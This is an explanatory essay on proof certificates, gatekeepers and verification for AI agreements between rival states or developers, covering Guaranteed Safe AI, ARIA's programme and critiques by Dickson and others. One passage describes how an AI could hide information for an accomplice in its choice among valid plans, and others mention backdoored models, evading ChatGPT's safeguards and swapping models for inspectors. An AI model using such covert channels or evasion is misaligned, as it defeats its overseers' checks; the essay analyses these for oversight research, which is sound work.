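# Proof certificates for AI agreements between parties that do not trust each other

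## What a proof certificate is and what it leaves open

A proof certificate is data that accompanies a result and lets a simple program confirm that the result has a stated property. Programmers have used such certificates for decades to catch bugs. Some AI safety researchers now want to use them in agreements about AI between parties that do not trust each other.

Two AI developers, or two states, might each accept a limit on AI if they could see that the other was keeping it. The limit might cover what a deployed system may do or how much computation goes into training one. Neither side will let the other check compliance by inspecting its model, code and logs, because anyone who obtains a model's weights (the numbers that are set in training and determine how the model behaves) can run the model, and the logs of a commercial or military system reveal how its owner uses it. Each side is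 then left with the other's word, which rivals have little reason to trust.

A proof certificate is meant to let one side prove mathematically that its system obeys the limit, and the other check the proof with a short program that it wrote itself or at least understands. This idea is part of Guaranteed Safe AI, a family of approaches that combine a mathematical model of the environment, an exact statement of what the system must do and a verifier to give quantitative safety guarantees. Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) set out a research programme of this kind for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In the second version of the programme's thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann says part of the original aim was a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper, a component that lets an AI system's output take effect only if its certificate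 passes the check. Ammann adds that timely international consensus on this has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools for producing and checking proofs, and on making society more resilient.

### Certifying algorithms

The basic definition of a proof certificate comes from the study of ordinary algorithms. A conventional program takes an input *x* and returns an output *y*, and the user has to trust that *y* is correct. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes programs that also return a witness *w*, which the user can use to confirm that *y* is correct for *x*. The witness is the certificate, and whoever or whatever produces it is the prover. A separate program, the checker, computes a predicate W(*x*, *y*, *w*) and accepts if it is true.

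The predicate has to satisfy one logical condition. Write ψ(*x*, *y*) for "*y* is a correct output for *x*". Then, for all *x*, *y* and *w*,

W(*x*, *y*, *w*) ⟹ ψ(*x*, *y*).

McConnell and colleagues add two requirements, which they deliberately leave informal: W must be trivial to compute, and the implication must have a simple proof. A certificate is useful only if both hold. If *w* were a full record of the program's run, a checker could easily replay it, but the user would still need a proof that the program is correct, which is the work a certificate should save. If W were simply ψ, the implication would be trivial, but the checker would have to solve the original problem.

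Their introductory example is testing whether a graph is bipartite. A graph is a set of points (nodes) with lines (edges) between some of them. It is bipartite if one can colour every node red or green so that each edge joins a red node to a green one. An ordinary program only answers yes or no, while a certifying program also supplies a colouring to support a "yes" or an odd cycle (a closed path with an odd number of edges) to support a "no".

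For example, a graph might have six nodes, A to F, and seven edges (A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E, E–F, F–A and A–D). The prover answers "yes" and sends a colouring in which A, C and E are red and B, D and F are green. The checker compares the colours at the two ends of each edge. A is red and B is green, B is green and C is red, and so on round the ring to F–A. A–D also joins red to green, so the checker has confirmed the answer with seven comparisons.

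If the edge A–C replaces A–D, the prover answers "no" and sends the path A–B, B–C, C–A. The checker confirms that all three edges are in the graph, that the path ends where it began, and that its number of edges is odd. This proves the answer because if A is red, B must be green and C red, but then A–C joins two red nodes. Starting with green fails in the same way. The user only has to understand why this witness proves this answer, and need not know the theorem that every non-bipartite graph contains an odd cycle. That theorem matters to the author of the prover, because it guarantees that every "no" answer has a witness.

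The checker must work from its own copy of *x*. Suppose the prover supplied the edge list of the second graph and left out A–C. The remaining edges form a ring of six, the old colouring passes on every edge, and the checker accepts a false "yes". McConnell and colleagues therefore have the checker keep a private copy of the input or watch for changes to it. That is a small precaution in a library of graph programs, but when *x* is a description of a rival's AI system, the inspecting party (the company, state or body that wants to know whether another party complies) may have no other copy to compare it with.

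Mehlhorn and Näher, who co-wrote the paper, adopted the method for LEDA, a software library of algorithms, after they had released a faulty program for deciding whether a graph can be drawn without crossing edges. The module for that problem has 900 lines of code, and its checkers have 130. For the problem of pairing up as many nodes as possible, the figures are 280 and 26, and a user who trusts the 26 lines need not read the 280. For some problems, certificates multiply the running time by a factor of between two and ten. For a few, the best certifying algorithm known in 2010 was slower than the ordinary one by a margin that grew with the size of the graph. A rejection shows only that the output or the witness is faulty, so a correct output with a faulty witness also fails. A failed check between states would therefore be a reason to ask questions, but it would hardly prove a breach.

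### Proof-carrying code

The graph certificates cover one answer at a time. Necula and Lee (1996) attached proofs to whole programs in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, and *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) gave the theory in more detail. In this setting, a code consumer wants to run a program but does not trust the code producer who wrote it.

The consumer first publishes a safety policy. In one of Necula and Lee's examples, the consumer is the core of an operating system, which keeps a table of data about its users' processes. Each process has an entry of two words, a tag and a data word. A process's code may read both words of its own entry, may write the data word only if the tag is not zero, and may not touch any other entry. The producer writes a program, and a mechanical procedure turns the program's instructions into a logical formula whose truth guarantees that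 no instruction breaks the policy. The producer proves the formula and ships the proof with the program. The consumer recomputes the formula from the program it received and checks that the proof proves that formula, so the producer cannot substitute a proof of an easier one. If the check passes, the consumer can run the program as often as it likes without further supervision. If someone alters the program or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the program is still safe.

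Necula and Lee tried this on network packet filters, small programs that select which incoming data an application receives. Each program had to be checked only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. Their software also found the proofs for these filters automatically, but they did not expect this to work in general and named automating the search for proofs as one of the most serious obstacles to wide use.

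A formal proof is a sequence of steps, each of which applies one of a fixed set of rules to what came before. Checking a proof is easier than finding one because a checker can look at each step by itself, while a prover has to choose each step from many possible ones, most of which don't lead to a proof. If a program contains a loop, the prover also has to invent a statement that stays true on every pass, which Necula calls very difficult in the general case. Logical formulas show a similar difference. For example, a formula with 50 true-or-false variables has about 10¹⁵ possible assignments, and a naive search for one that makes the formula true may run through most of them. Checking a proposed assignment takes a single reading of the formula.

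That example is a favorable case for certificates, however, because it only requires showing that something exists. Nobody knows how to give a short proof of unsatisfiability for every unsatisfiable formula, and most complexity theorists doubt that it can be done. Safety claims tend to be of this second kind, because they require showing that none of an enormous number of inputs leads the system to do something forbidden. Checking a proof still takes little computation relative to its length, but the proof may be very long or too hard for anyone to find.

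Ammann hopes to handle such cases with compact certificates of a special form. For a controller that should keep a power grid stable, one candidate is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of the grid. The number falls as the grid settles, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. AI systems would search for the function, and a small trusted checker would confirm that it has the required properties.

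### What a certificate could be about

An agreement on AI could call for certificates of very different things, and the difficulty varies accordingly.

The most modest is a single output or plan. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes that AI agents attach a certificate to selected actions, and that the receiving system refuse an action whose certificate fails. The policy becomes an equation. Suppose that a payment *p* must equal the invoice *i*, and that the payee *r* must be one of two approved firms, *a* or *b*. In Gabbay's translation an equality becomes a squared difference, "and" becomes addition and "or" becomes multiplication, so the policy reads

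(*p* − *i*)² + (*r* − *a*)²(*r* − *b*)² = 0.

Neither term can be negative, so the sum is zero exactly when both conditions hold. The payment then comes with a cryptographic proof of the equation, so the recipient need not know how the agent works internally or whether it means well. Gabbay only outlines this method, and a usable implementation does not yet exist. Even a perfect implementation would need a new certificate for each payment.

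A certificate can also cover a piece of software or a trained model, as in proof-carrying code. It then claims that the system meets a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do, for every input the specification allows. The proof does not have to be repeated each time the system is used. If the system acts on its surroundings, the proof holds only relative to a world model, which is a mathematical description of the environment. Such a certificate would be far more useful to an inspecting party than a certified payment, but it is also far harder to produce.

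Parties that agree to cap the computation used to train a model need to verify that a past training run produced these weights from a given program and dataset, using no more than the agreed number of operations. McConnell and colleagues describe a related construction. Given a deterministic program and a formal proof that it is correct, they build a witness from the program's text, the proof and a complete record of the run. They concede that this is not a practical way to obtain certificates. For a large training run, the record would be enormous and would contain much of what the developer wants to hide. It would also show only that the computation leads from the data to the weights, not when or where anyone carried it out.

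### Tests, attestations and zero-knowledge proofs

Unlike a test result, which covers only the inputs somebody tried, a certificate for software covers all inputs within the scope of its specification and world model.

An attestation is a chip's signed report of what software it is running. Unlike a proof, it concerns a physical machine. Its reliability depends on the chip and on keeping the signing key safe, and it is not evidence that the software behaves well. Gabbay similarly distinguishes a signature, which authenticates the origin of a message, from a certificate that an action is valid.

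A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else about the secret data. McConnell and colleagues note that the owner of a certifying program can keep its code private, since users only need to see the checker. Their general construction exposes the code, because the code is part of the witness, but they suggest that zero-knowledge proofs might restore privacy.

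### Which algorithm ran

The original scheme does not detect a producer who lies about which algorithm ran. For example, a company might tell a customer that its audited planner computed a delivery route when an unaudited program did, and supply a witness that the route is the shortest. The predicate W(*x*, *y*, *w*) takes only the map, the route and the witness, so if the route is the shortest, the checker accepts it whichever program computed it.

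McConnell and colleagues count resistance to tampering as a strength of certifying programs. If someone tampers with the program, they argue, either the checker rejects the result or the user receives a correct one and has no reason to care. That argument is convincing for a task like planning delivery routes. But an agreement between rivals is often about the program itself. The inspecting party wants to know whether a forbidden model is in use, and a correct answer doesn't settle that, because a forbidden model can produce one too.

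Even if the witness includes the program's text, the checker can confirm only that program P yields *y* when given *x*, not that the producer actually used P. Proof-carrying code avoids this problem because the consumer runs, on its own machine, the same copy of the program whose proof it checked. In the AI case, the producer keeps the model and runs it in its own data centre.

### What an accepted certificate leaves open

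The trusted base is everything that must be correct or honest for the checker's acceptance to mean what it is supposed to mean. Much of the appeal of certificates is that they keep this base small. This section groups what remains in it under five questions for convenience, though none of the works above uses this division.

1. Is the checker right? A faulty checker may accept a false claim. Its small size helps, and people can prove a checker correct in its turn, as Rizkallah, in *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification*, reports for checkers from LEDA.

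2. Does the proved statement say what the parties meant? If a checker for a sorting program tests only that the output is in order, a program that returns 1, 2, 3 whatever it receives will pass every time. The checker also has to compare the output's elements with the input's. Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them.

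3. Does the world model hold? Necula and Lee proved their programs safe on a simplified processor, without the pipeline, cache, timing and interrupts of the real chip. They had a good reason, since a complete description would be so complex that few would trust it. But no theorem about the simplified processor can rule out a leak of data through timing.

4. Is this the machine in use? Ammann treats this as unfinished work: an outsider needs good reason to believe that a proof pertains to the system in question and not to some other system.

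5. Is there another machine that nobody declared? Undeclared activity means relevant systems or computation that a party has not reported and for which it offers no certificate. A state could submit flawless certificates for every system on its list and train another in a building that is not on the list.

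## The case that certificates need only minimal trust

The claim that rivals could rely on proof certificates comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), the position paper that introduced Guaranteed Safe AI. They write that certificates can show conformity to "auditable-to-all-parties specifications" in a way that "requires minimal trust", and that this kind of verification is critical to coordination among many parties. They give the example of nuclear treaties and say, without citing a study of them, that states ratified several largely because each could verify that the others were not using nuclear activities for military purposes.

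The claim takes up a single paragraph of the paper. Ammann, one of the paper's 17 authors, later filled in several missing steps in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). With her additions, the strongest version of the argument is as follows.

1. Rivals will keep a limit on AI only if each can find out whether the other is keeping it, without taking the other's word.
2. The parties can write the limit as an exact specification, relative to a world model, and every party can read and dispute both.
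3. If a system keeps the limit, its owner can produce a certificate to that effect, with AI doing most of the work.
4. Each party can check the certificate with a short program that it wrote or understands. It need not trust the owner or the AI that found the proof.
5. The owner can let others check the certificate without giving away its model, code or data.
6. Cryptography and secure hardware can tie the certificate to the system in use.
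7. Therefore certificates can give rivals the assurance that an agreement on AI needs.

The parties still depend on the trusted base, but the other side's honesty is no longer part of it.

### Why rivals need verification

A small game with illustrative payoffs shows why. Suppose two states agree to limit the computation they use to train AI. If both keep the limit, each receives 3. A state that cheats while the other complies gains a lead and receives 5 if nobody notices. If the other state finds out, the cheater loses both the lead and the agreement, and receives 1.

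Let *d* be the probability that the other state finds out. Cheating then has an expected payoff of

5(1 − *d*) + 1 × *d* = 5 − 4*d*.

Keeping the limit is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, that is, when *d* is at least 0.5. If neither state can see what the other is doing, *d* is close to zero and cheating yields nearly 5. Each state knows that the other has the same incentive to cheat, so they may never sign an agreement that would have left both better off.

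More generally, if the payoffs are *R* for compliance, *T* for undetected cheating and *P* for detected cheating, then *d* must be at least (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). If a lead in AI is so valuable that the payoff from undetected cheating is 9, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75. States that expect the lead to be decisive therefore need better verification than states that expect a modest advantage.

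False alarms raise the threshold too. If the other state wrongly accuses an honest one with probability *f*, and the agreement then collapses as it would after real cheating, the expected payoff from honesty is 3 − 2*f*, so *d* must be at least 0.5 + 0.5*f*. When *f* is 0.2, *d* must be at least 0.6. Certificates can cause false alarms because a compliant system may come with a faulty proof.

Game theorists call a contest between an inspector and a possible cheat an inspection game. The game here is a simplified version in which *d* is fixed, but a real cheat has several methods to choose from and will pick the one that the other side is least likely to detect. Suppose that the other state would catch a false certificate 99 times in 100 but would notice an undeclared data centre only one time in five. The expected payoff is 1.04 for a false certificate and 4.2 for an undeclared data centre,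 so the cheat builds the data centre. A perfect certificate checker would not change that choice, because *d* for the cheat's best method would still be 0.2.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues define a Guaranteed Safe AI system by its world model, specification and verifier. Their verifier does the work of both prover and checker. They say the specification should ideally reflect a collective decision about risk.

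In one of their examples, which comes close to something rivals might agree on, an AI system divides a data centre's computers among several customers. The specification requires the system to follow the contracts and the law, including any cap on computation, and to protect the centre against break-ins. The world model describes the computers, the separation between customers and the "cryptographically secured hardware". A proof could then establish that the system never allots a customer more computation than the cap allows, but not that the hardware is secure, because that is an assumption of the world model.

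The verifier usually acts as a gatekeeper, so the guarantee does not depend on how the developer trained the AI or on whether anyone understands its inner workings. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose monitoring the system in use and switching to a trustworthy backup if events contradict the world model. The developer could deploy the system for a fixed period and shut it down unless the verifier approved it again. In an agreement between rivals, this would amount to a certificate with an expiry date.

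The paper ranks the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The scale for world models runs from level 0, where all assumptions are implicit, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world and no model is needed. Specifications range from none to a complete encoding of everything people might want, and verifiers have the longest scale.

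| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Tests the system, at first ad hoc, then with a standard set of tests, then with tests that fill in a template at random |
| 4–5 | Searches automatically for inputs that make the system fail, at level 5 with a view of its internal states |
| 6–7 | Samples inputs by a method that would cover all of them if it ran forever, at level 7 starting where trouble is most likely |
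| 8 | Also calculates how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | Gives a reliable upper bound on the probability of failure, which a formal proof can put at zero relative to the world model |
| 10 | Gives a guarantee of the same kind with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need level 8, 9 or 10, but rivals probably cannot rely on all three. A level 8 result comes from running a tool on the system, so a rival who wants to confirm it must either get access to the system and repeat the run, or trust whoever ran it. But the owner can hand over a formal proof for the rival to check elsewhere. The claim about minimal trust therefore rests mostly on formal proofs.

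According to a footnote in the paper, nobody has to reach level 10, because people only need to understand the checker, which can be a few hundred lines of human-written code. The footnote cites Megill for this figure. Megill created Metamath, a system for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check.

### Proofs from an untrusted AI

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) describes that checker in more detail. The checker is 300 lines of Python, takes time proportional to the length of the proof, and can check any proof in the set theory on which most of mathematics rests. Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote the 2024 paper, so the two works are not independent support for the claim.

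They would let AI write programs and their proofs, but not the checker. People would still control the specification, and AI would help them notice what they had left out. However intelligent an AI becomes, they argue, it cannot prove a falsehood. As long as the checker is sound, then, an AI that wants to deceive its users is no more dangerous as a prover than an honest one that makes mistakes.

An AI might still do harm through its choice among correct answers. Suppose 1,023 plans would meet the specification and the AI may also decline to answer. It then has 1,024 options, and its choice can carry 10 bits of hidden information to an accomplice. Ammann would ask for a second proof that the proposed solution is the only one. The AI could then only give that solution or decline, so its choice could carry only one bit. Where uniqueness is too hard to prove, she would settle for an upper limit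 on the information in the choice.

All this assumes that the AI can find proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro expect the search to become much easier if a prover can split the problem into parts. If each step offers two choices, a 40-step proof is one of 2⁴⁰ candidates, about a trillion. A prover that can split the problem into two 20-step parts has to search only 2²⁰ + 2²⁰ candidates, about two million. They were optimistic in 2023 because a system from the year before had proved 82.6% of Metamath's theorems. In 2025, Ammann pointed to a rise from 26% to 63% within a year on miniF2F, a set of formally stated competition problems.

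Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if a computer system is safe, a proof of its safety must exist. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in all models has a proof. They also point out that even the largest computer has a finite number of states. One could therefore, in principle, prove that a system is safe by examining every state. But a machine with one gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8 billion states, far too many to examine.

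They do not expect to prove much about large neural networks directly. Instead, a neural network would learn how to do a task, and AI would then turn what it had learned into ordinary code with a proof attached. In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro agrees that direct verification is unlikely to be practical for systems like today's language models, and says this is why both papers focus on gatekeepers.

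Tegmark and Omohundro go beyond certificates and propose "provable contracts", in which secure hardware allows an action only after checking that it complies with a formal specification. For example, a DNA synthesiser would not make a sequence without a proof of safety, and an AI chip would not run a program without a proof that the program complied with the rules. Further contracts would govern changes to the rules, perhaps by fixing a voting procedure. In the game above, a certificate raises the probability of detection, while a provable contract is supposed to make cheating impossible on the machine that enforces it.

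They believe that networks of such contracts could eliminate social dilemmas, in which each party gains by acting selfishly although all would do better by cooperating. That is a lot to expect of hardware that does not exist, and their own list of unsolved problems includes a framework for provably compliant hardware and formal models of tamper detection. Omohundro likewise writes in his comment that proofs about software are enough if an attacker can use only the digital channels that the designers provided, but that physical attacks call for a model of the device and for proofs that go beyond common practice. Rivals would also have to install the hardware in every machine that mattered, because a cheat would otherwise use a machine without it.

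### What rivals could certify

Ammann applies the architecture directly to agreements. She says the parties could in principle certify any property they can specify. Her examples are that a DNA sequence being ordered has not been flagged as potentially dangerous, and that a computing cluster has used no more than a certain number of operations in training. She adds that the parties could verify such properties in zero knowledge.

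Ammann does not give a protocol, but one for training might start with a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the file of finished weights without revealing it. The developer would then prove in zero knowledge that it knows a program, a dataset and a record of a run that produces those weights in at most, say, 10²⁵ operations. The rival would learn the fingerprint, the cap and the fact that the proof passed. Ammann's example requires more, because it is about a cluster, which may have done other work besides the one run that the proof covers. To certify the cluster's total, the parties would need a record of its activity that the owner could not edit, which mathematics alone does not provide.

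In the DNA example, the difficulty of certification depends on the exact property. Ammann's version needs a list of flagged sequences and a program that checks each order against it. Omohundro prefers a list of permitted sequences, perhaps from a biosafety board, and a machine that makes nothing else. Dalrymple and colleagues want an AI system to verify that the risk of harmful use stays below a set bound for any given sequence. A short program can compare an order with a list, but verifying a bound on risk requires a model of how molecular structure leads to disease. Rivals could therefore certify a list comparison much sooner, though it would protect them only as well as the list did.

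The usual alternative to a certificate is a test, and Ammann thinks rivals would find test results much harder to trust. Suppose a company reports that its testers could not get a model to help with a biological weapon. A rival would want to know which prompts they tried, how long they tried and what the model answered. The company has commercial and perhaps security reasons to keep that secret. Even a full record might not settle the question. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its precautions within a day of its release. A dishonest developer could also plant a backdoor that testers would have little hope of finding without its trigger.

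But it is far from clear that a certificate could replace this test. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who took part in the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted, had objected in a talk that model weights are intractable to reason about. Ammann largely agrees. She explains in a footnote that Guaranteed Safe AI seeks guarantees about the formal world model, which might contain some small neural networks, and not about large AI models. This is in some tension with her statement elsewhere in the post that the approach can show properties to be true "for a given AI model".

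The two remarks are compatible if the guarantee covers only what passes through a gatekeeper. Rivals could then certify that no plan from a certain model reaches the controls of a power grid without a valid proof, but not that the model is incapable of helping with a biological weapon, which the company's testers were trying to find out. Many limits that rivals might want to place on AI concern what a model can do, and the case for certificates is much weaker for those limits than the phrase "any property" suggests.

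Ammann recommends the approach only for well-understood fields that are not dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She does not recommend it for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal specification of safety.

The critic Andrew Dickson asks how anyone can know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. Ammann replies that cryptographic authentication, supported by governance mechanisms built into the hardware, can bind a certificate to a system. Ammann grants that the parties would also need assurance that nobody had tampered with that hardware.

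### What became of ARIA's programme

Ammann's reply did not persuade Hatfield-Dodds. In a comment on her post, he called the agenda vaporware and asked for a demonstration project. Another commenter thought this unfair, since the paper was less than a year old and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and others were funding projects that would test the agenda.

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme was the obvious place to look for such a demonstration. In his first thesis, Dalrymple promised a compelling proof of concept by the end of the programme. One group would create the languages and tools for world models, specifications and proofs. A single non-profit would receive £18 million to develop the necessary machine learning, and ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals for that award. Nine other teams would try the results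 in practice, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

In a later edition of the thesis, ARIA added a section on international cooperation that mentioned joint workshops and working groups, shared funding and exchange of information. These are ways for countries to do research together, but they would not have tested whether rivals could rely on each other's certificates.

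Dalrymple changed direction in November 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he had expected. He now expected many of the skills the £18 million was meant to develop to appear soon without that funding, and he thought he would probably have selected none of the applicants. ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple wanted to extend the tools to software and hardware verification instead. His leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for internet connections between critical systems.

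This is mildly encouraging for the argument about certificates, because it suggests that AI will be able to do much of the proving without a special research effort. A less encouraging sign is why ARIA dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems, which was meant to demonstrate a much less risky way to deploy AI than general access through a chat interface. ARIA said that rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available. A gatekeeper restrains only the AI behind it, so if a cheat can obtain a similar model elsewhere and run it without a gatekeeper, the certificates of the guarded systems do little to raise *d*.

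Dalrymple then became a technical adviser, and Ammann took over as director. In the second thesis, Ammann moved the £18 million to tools and made cybersecurity the first application. She is less hopeful about an international consensus, but she still wants certificates to be useful to people who did not produce them. Her examples are a regulator that accepts a supplier's safety case and a team that builds on another team's verified component. In both cases, the parties are far less suspicious of each other than rival states making an agreement would be.

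The programme is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. ARIA says they range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. More projects may follow, since Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA: Safeguarded AI - Cybersecurity* gives 31 October 2026 as the next deadline for proposals. Each successful team will receive £2.5 million to £3.5 million to build products that AI verifies and a separate team, also using AI, tries to break into.

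The best evidence that verified software can withstand attack predates the programme. Ammann cites HACMS, a project of the American defence research agency DARPA, in which verified components on real systems, including a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers. ARIA highlights, among its own results, a team that interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. ARIA's programme page lists no finished gatekeeper and no trial in which one party checked a certificate from another party it distrusted. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

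## The case that proofs about deployed systems cannot be checked at a distance

In 2024, Andrew Dickson set out five challenges to using formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a specification) to make AI safe. The first four mostly concern the difficulty of modeling the physical world, including human biology and the initial conditions of a simulation. The fifth bears directly on agreements, and a trial in which one party checks a certificate from another that it distrusts would have to overcome it. Dickson asks what a distrustful reader has learned from a proof about a machine once a computer has confirmed every step.

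### From the page to the machine

Anyone can check a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, because everything needed is on the page. The reader does not need access to a laboratory or confirmation that the primes are the same ones the author meant. Dalrymple and colleagues expect certificates for AI systems to be just as easy to check at a distance, but Dickson denies this.

His test case is the DNA synthesiser that Tegmark and Omohundro imagined, which comes with a proof that it cannot make harmful DNA. If a customer runs the checker and it accepts the proof, the customer knows that any machine built to a certain design cannot make harmful DNA. But the customer's own machine may have different wiring, a manufacturing defect or a secret backdoor. The checker would still accept the proof, because it checks only files.

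The certificate establishes that a description of the machine meets the specification, but the customer wants to know whether the machine itself does. To conclude that it does, the customer must also know that the machine does nothing the description rules out. A proof about the description cannot establish this, so somebody has to gather evidence about the machine.

Dickson thinks this evidence would be very hard to get. The customer would need detailed designs of the hardware and software, as well as the time and skill to take the machine apart down to its smallest parts. Even then, it might be impossible in practice to confirm that every detail matched. But the premise does not require *M* to match *D* in every detail. For example, a fault in the synthesiser's display is harmless if the display cannot affect what the machine makes. The customer still has to establish that it cannot, and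 whoever plants a backdoor will try to make it look like a harmless part.

One commenter complained that Dickson argues against a stronger proposal than the one his opponents made. Dickson assumes the proof would have to draw on years of simulated encounters between viruses and human bodies, but the commenter points to narrower aims, such as a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. The complaint is only partly fair, since Dalrymple and colleagues proposed to bound the risk from any sequence. The commenter also concedes that Dickson's criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro's more extreme claims is somewhat reasonable.

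Omohundro defends his own paper in much the same way, arguing that a gatekeeper that only compares orders with his list of permitted sequences needs no model of the human body. That is a good answer to the objection about biology, but it does not answer the fifth challenge, because a customer cannot tell by looking at a synthesiser whether the gatekeeper is inside.

In the discussion below the post *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), Omohundro comes close to conceding Dickson's point. He writes that mechanical engineers have good models of how steel beams bend, but that an adversary who can interfere with the beams' manufacture can invalidate those models. He proposes including such vulnerabilities in the formal model. A buyer could only learn from that model what to look for, and would still need to find out how a particular beam was made.

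### Systems behind an internet connection

The synthesiser's owner can at least open the case, but someone who uses a chatbot over the internet sees only the text it returns. Dickson says that if the provider sends a proof that the chatbot will not harm its users, nobody can know that the proof matches the system producing the text. The provider could even use the certified model for requests that seem to come from an inspector and another model for the rest.

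Dickson's objection does not apply to a certificate for a single output, such as a delivery route or a payment, because the inspecting party receives the output with the certificate. But a limit on a rival's AI mostly concerns outputs that the inspecting party never receives. For example, a state that breaks a promise not to design weapons with a model is unlikely to send those designs to be checked.

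Dickson concludes that proofs about deployed AI systems would be worth little without comprehensive and continuous physical inspection. Inspectors would need access to the hardware, source code, design documents and toolchain (the programs that turn source code into something a machine can run).

Whether inspection must be continuous depends on how quickly a cheat can hide the evidence. Suppose a state runs a forbidden model on 30 days of the year, and inspectors arrive without warning on 12 days chosen at random. If they always recognise the model when it is running, they have about a 65% chance of catching the state at least once. In the game from the previous section, that would be enough to deter a state that expected a modest advantage from cheating, but not one that expected a decisive lead. However, an operator can shut a model down in minutes, so if guards at the gate can delay the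 inspectors for an hour, the chance of detection may fall close to zero. The case for a permanent presence then becomes much stronger.

Dickson doubts that the leading AI laboratories would agree to inspection on this scale, and he points out that it would create its own security problems. An inspector who can read a model's weights to compare them with a certificate can also copy them, so the owner would be giving away the secrets that the certificate was supposed to protect. This is the most damaging part of the argument for using certificates between rivals, because the parties who most need verification also have the most to lose from inspection.

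Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that cryptography and secure hardware can tie the certificate to the system, provided nobody has tampered with the hardware. This condition concedes a good deal, because a digital signature shows that the signer had the key, but not where the key was. If the owner extracts the key from the chip, any computer in the building can produce the same signature. So somebody still has to establish a fact about a physical object, as Dickson says.

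Ammann replies that inspectors might have to examine only a chip or a sealed enclosure, not the model's code and weights. If such hardware works, Dickson has overestimated how much inspection the certificates require and how many secrets that inspection would expose.

Omohundro has suggested reducing the intrusion in another way, with networks of sensors that come with proofs that they transmit nothing unless they detect a specified event. States might allow such sensors in places where they would bar human inspectors, and the sensors might help to find hidden AI systems. He says he does not yet understand the dynamics very well. There is also a circularity, because each sensor is itself a machine with a proof attached. The host would want to know that the installed sensor is the one the proof describes, and the other side would want to know that the host had not replaced it.

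### Proofs about programs and proofs about events

Dickson also gives an example that involves no deception. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. By Dickson's account, the tool guaranteed that the onboard software would not fail because of bugs in its own code. The guarantee did not cover the descent through the atmosphere, the success of the mission, or even the computer, where a short circuit or a defective transistor could have stopped a correct program.

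Perseverance landed safely partly because its parachute and engines worked. A proof about code can remove only the risk that comes from faults in the code. The example is limited as evidence about agreements, because the engineers knew which program was on board. An inspecting party would not know which program was running, and would also face all the uncertainties that PropCheck left open.

Computer scientists have argued about the worth of such proofs since the 1970s, and two papers from that dispute are still relevant. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that formal verifications of programs, however obtained, would not play the role in computer science that proofs play in mathematics. They said that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. Colleagues find mistakes as they read the proof, discuss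 it, simplify it and use the result in their own work. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that the verification of a real program is so long and dull that nobody will check it this way. They added that specifications of real programs are complicated and that the programs keep changing, which makes verification hard to justify.

The paper drew fierce criticism. Edsger Dijkstra, a pioneer of program proofs, dismissed an early version as "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". In his comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro still accuses the paper of setting computer science back by decades. The only evidence he offers for so large an effect from one article is the poor state of software since then.

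Certificates provide a better answer. A checker of a few hundred lines is short enough for many people to read, discuss and criticise. Every proof it accepts benefits from their scrutiny, so nobody has to read the proofs themselves. The point about specifications still holds, because a checker cannot establish whether a long and complicated specification means what its readers think it means.

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), one that would hold even if everyone read every proof. Fetzer argued that talk of verifying programs uses the word "program" ambiguously. It can mean an algorithm, which is a logical structure that one can prove things about, or a program running on a physical machine, whose physical effects one can learn about only from experience. He concluded that program verification, as a general and completely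 reliable way to guarantee how a program will perform, "is not even a theoretical possibility".

Ten computer scientists protested in a letter to the journal that Fetzer had attacked a caricature. They said that people who verify programs know they are working with a mathematical model and do not claim certainty about the hardware. They thus accepted Fetzer's main point and disputed only whether anyone had claimed more. The argument over Guaranteed Safe AI has gone much the same way. Dickson says that a proof cannot guarantee what happens in the world, and Ammann answers that the approach does not promise "100% safety".

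Fetzer was mainly concerned with machines that might not behave as the model predicts. The owner of such a machine can test it by running it. Dickson's challenge is harder to meet because the owner may want to pass one machine off as another, and the party trying to check has no access to either. That party therefore cannot use testing, the usual remedy for the limits of proof.

### Which gap a proof closes

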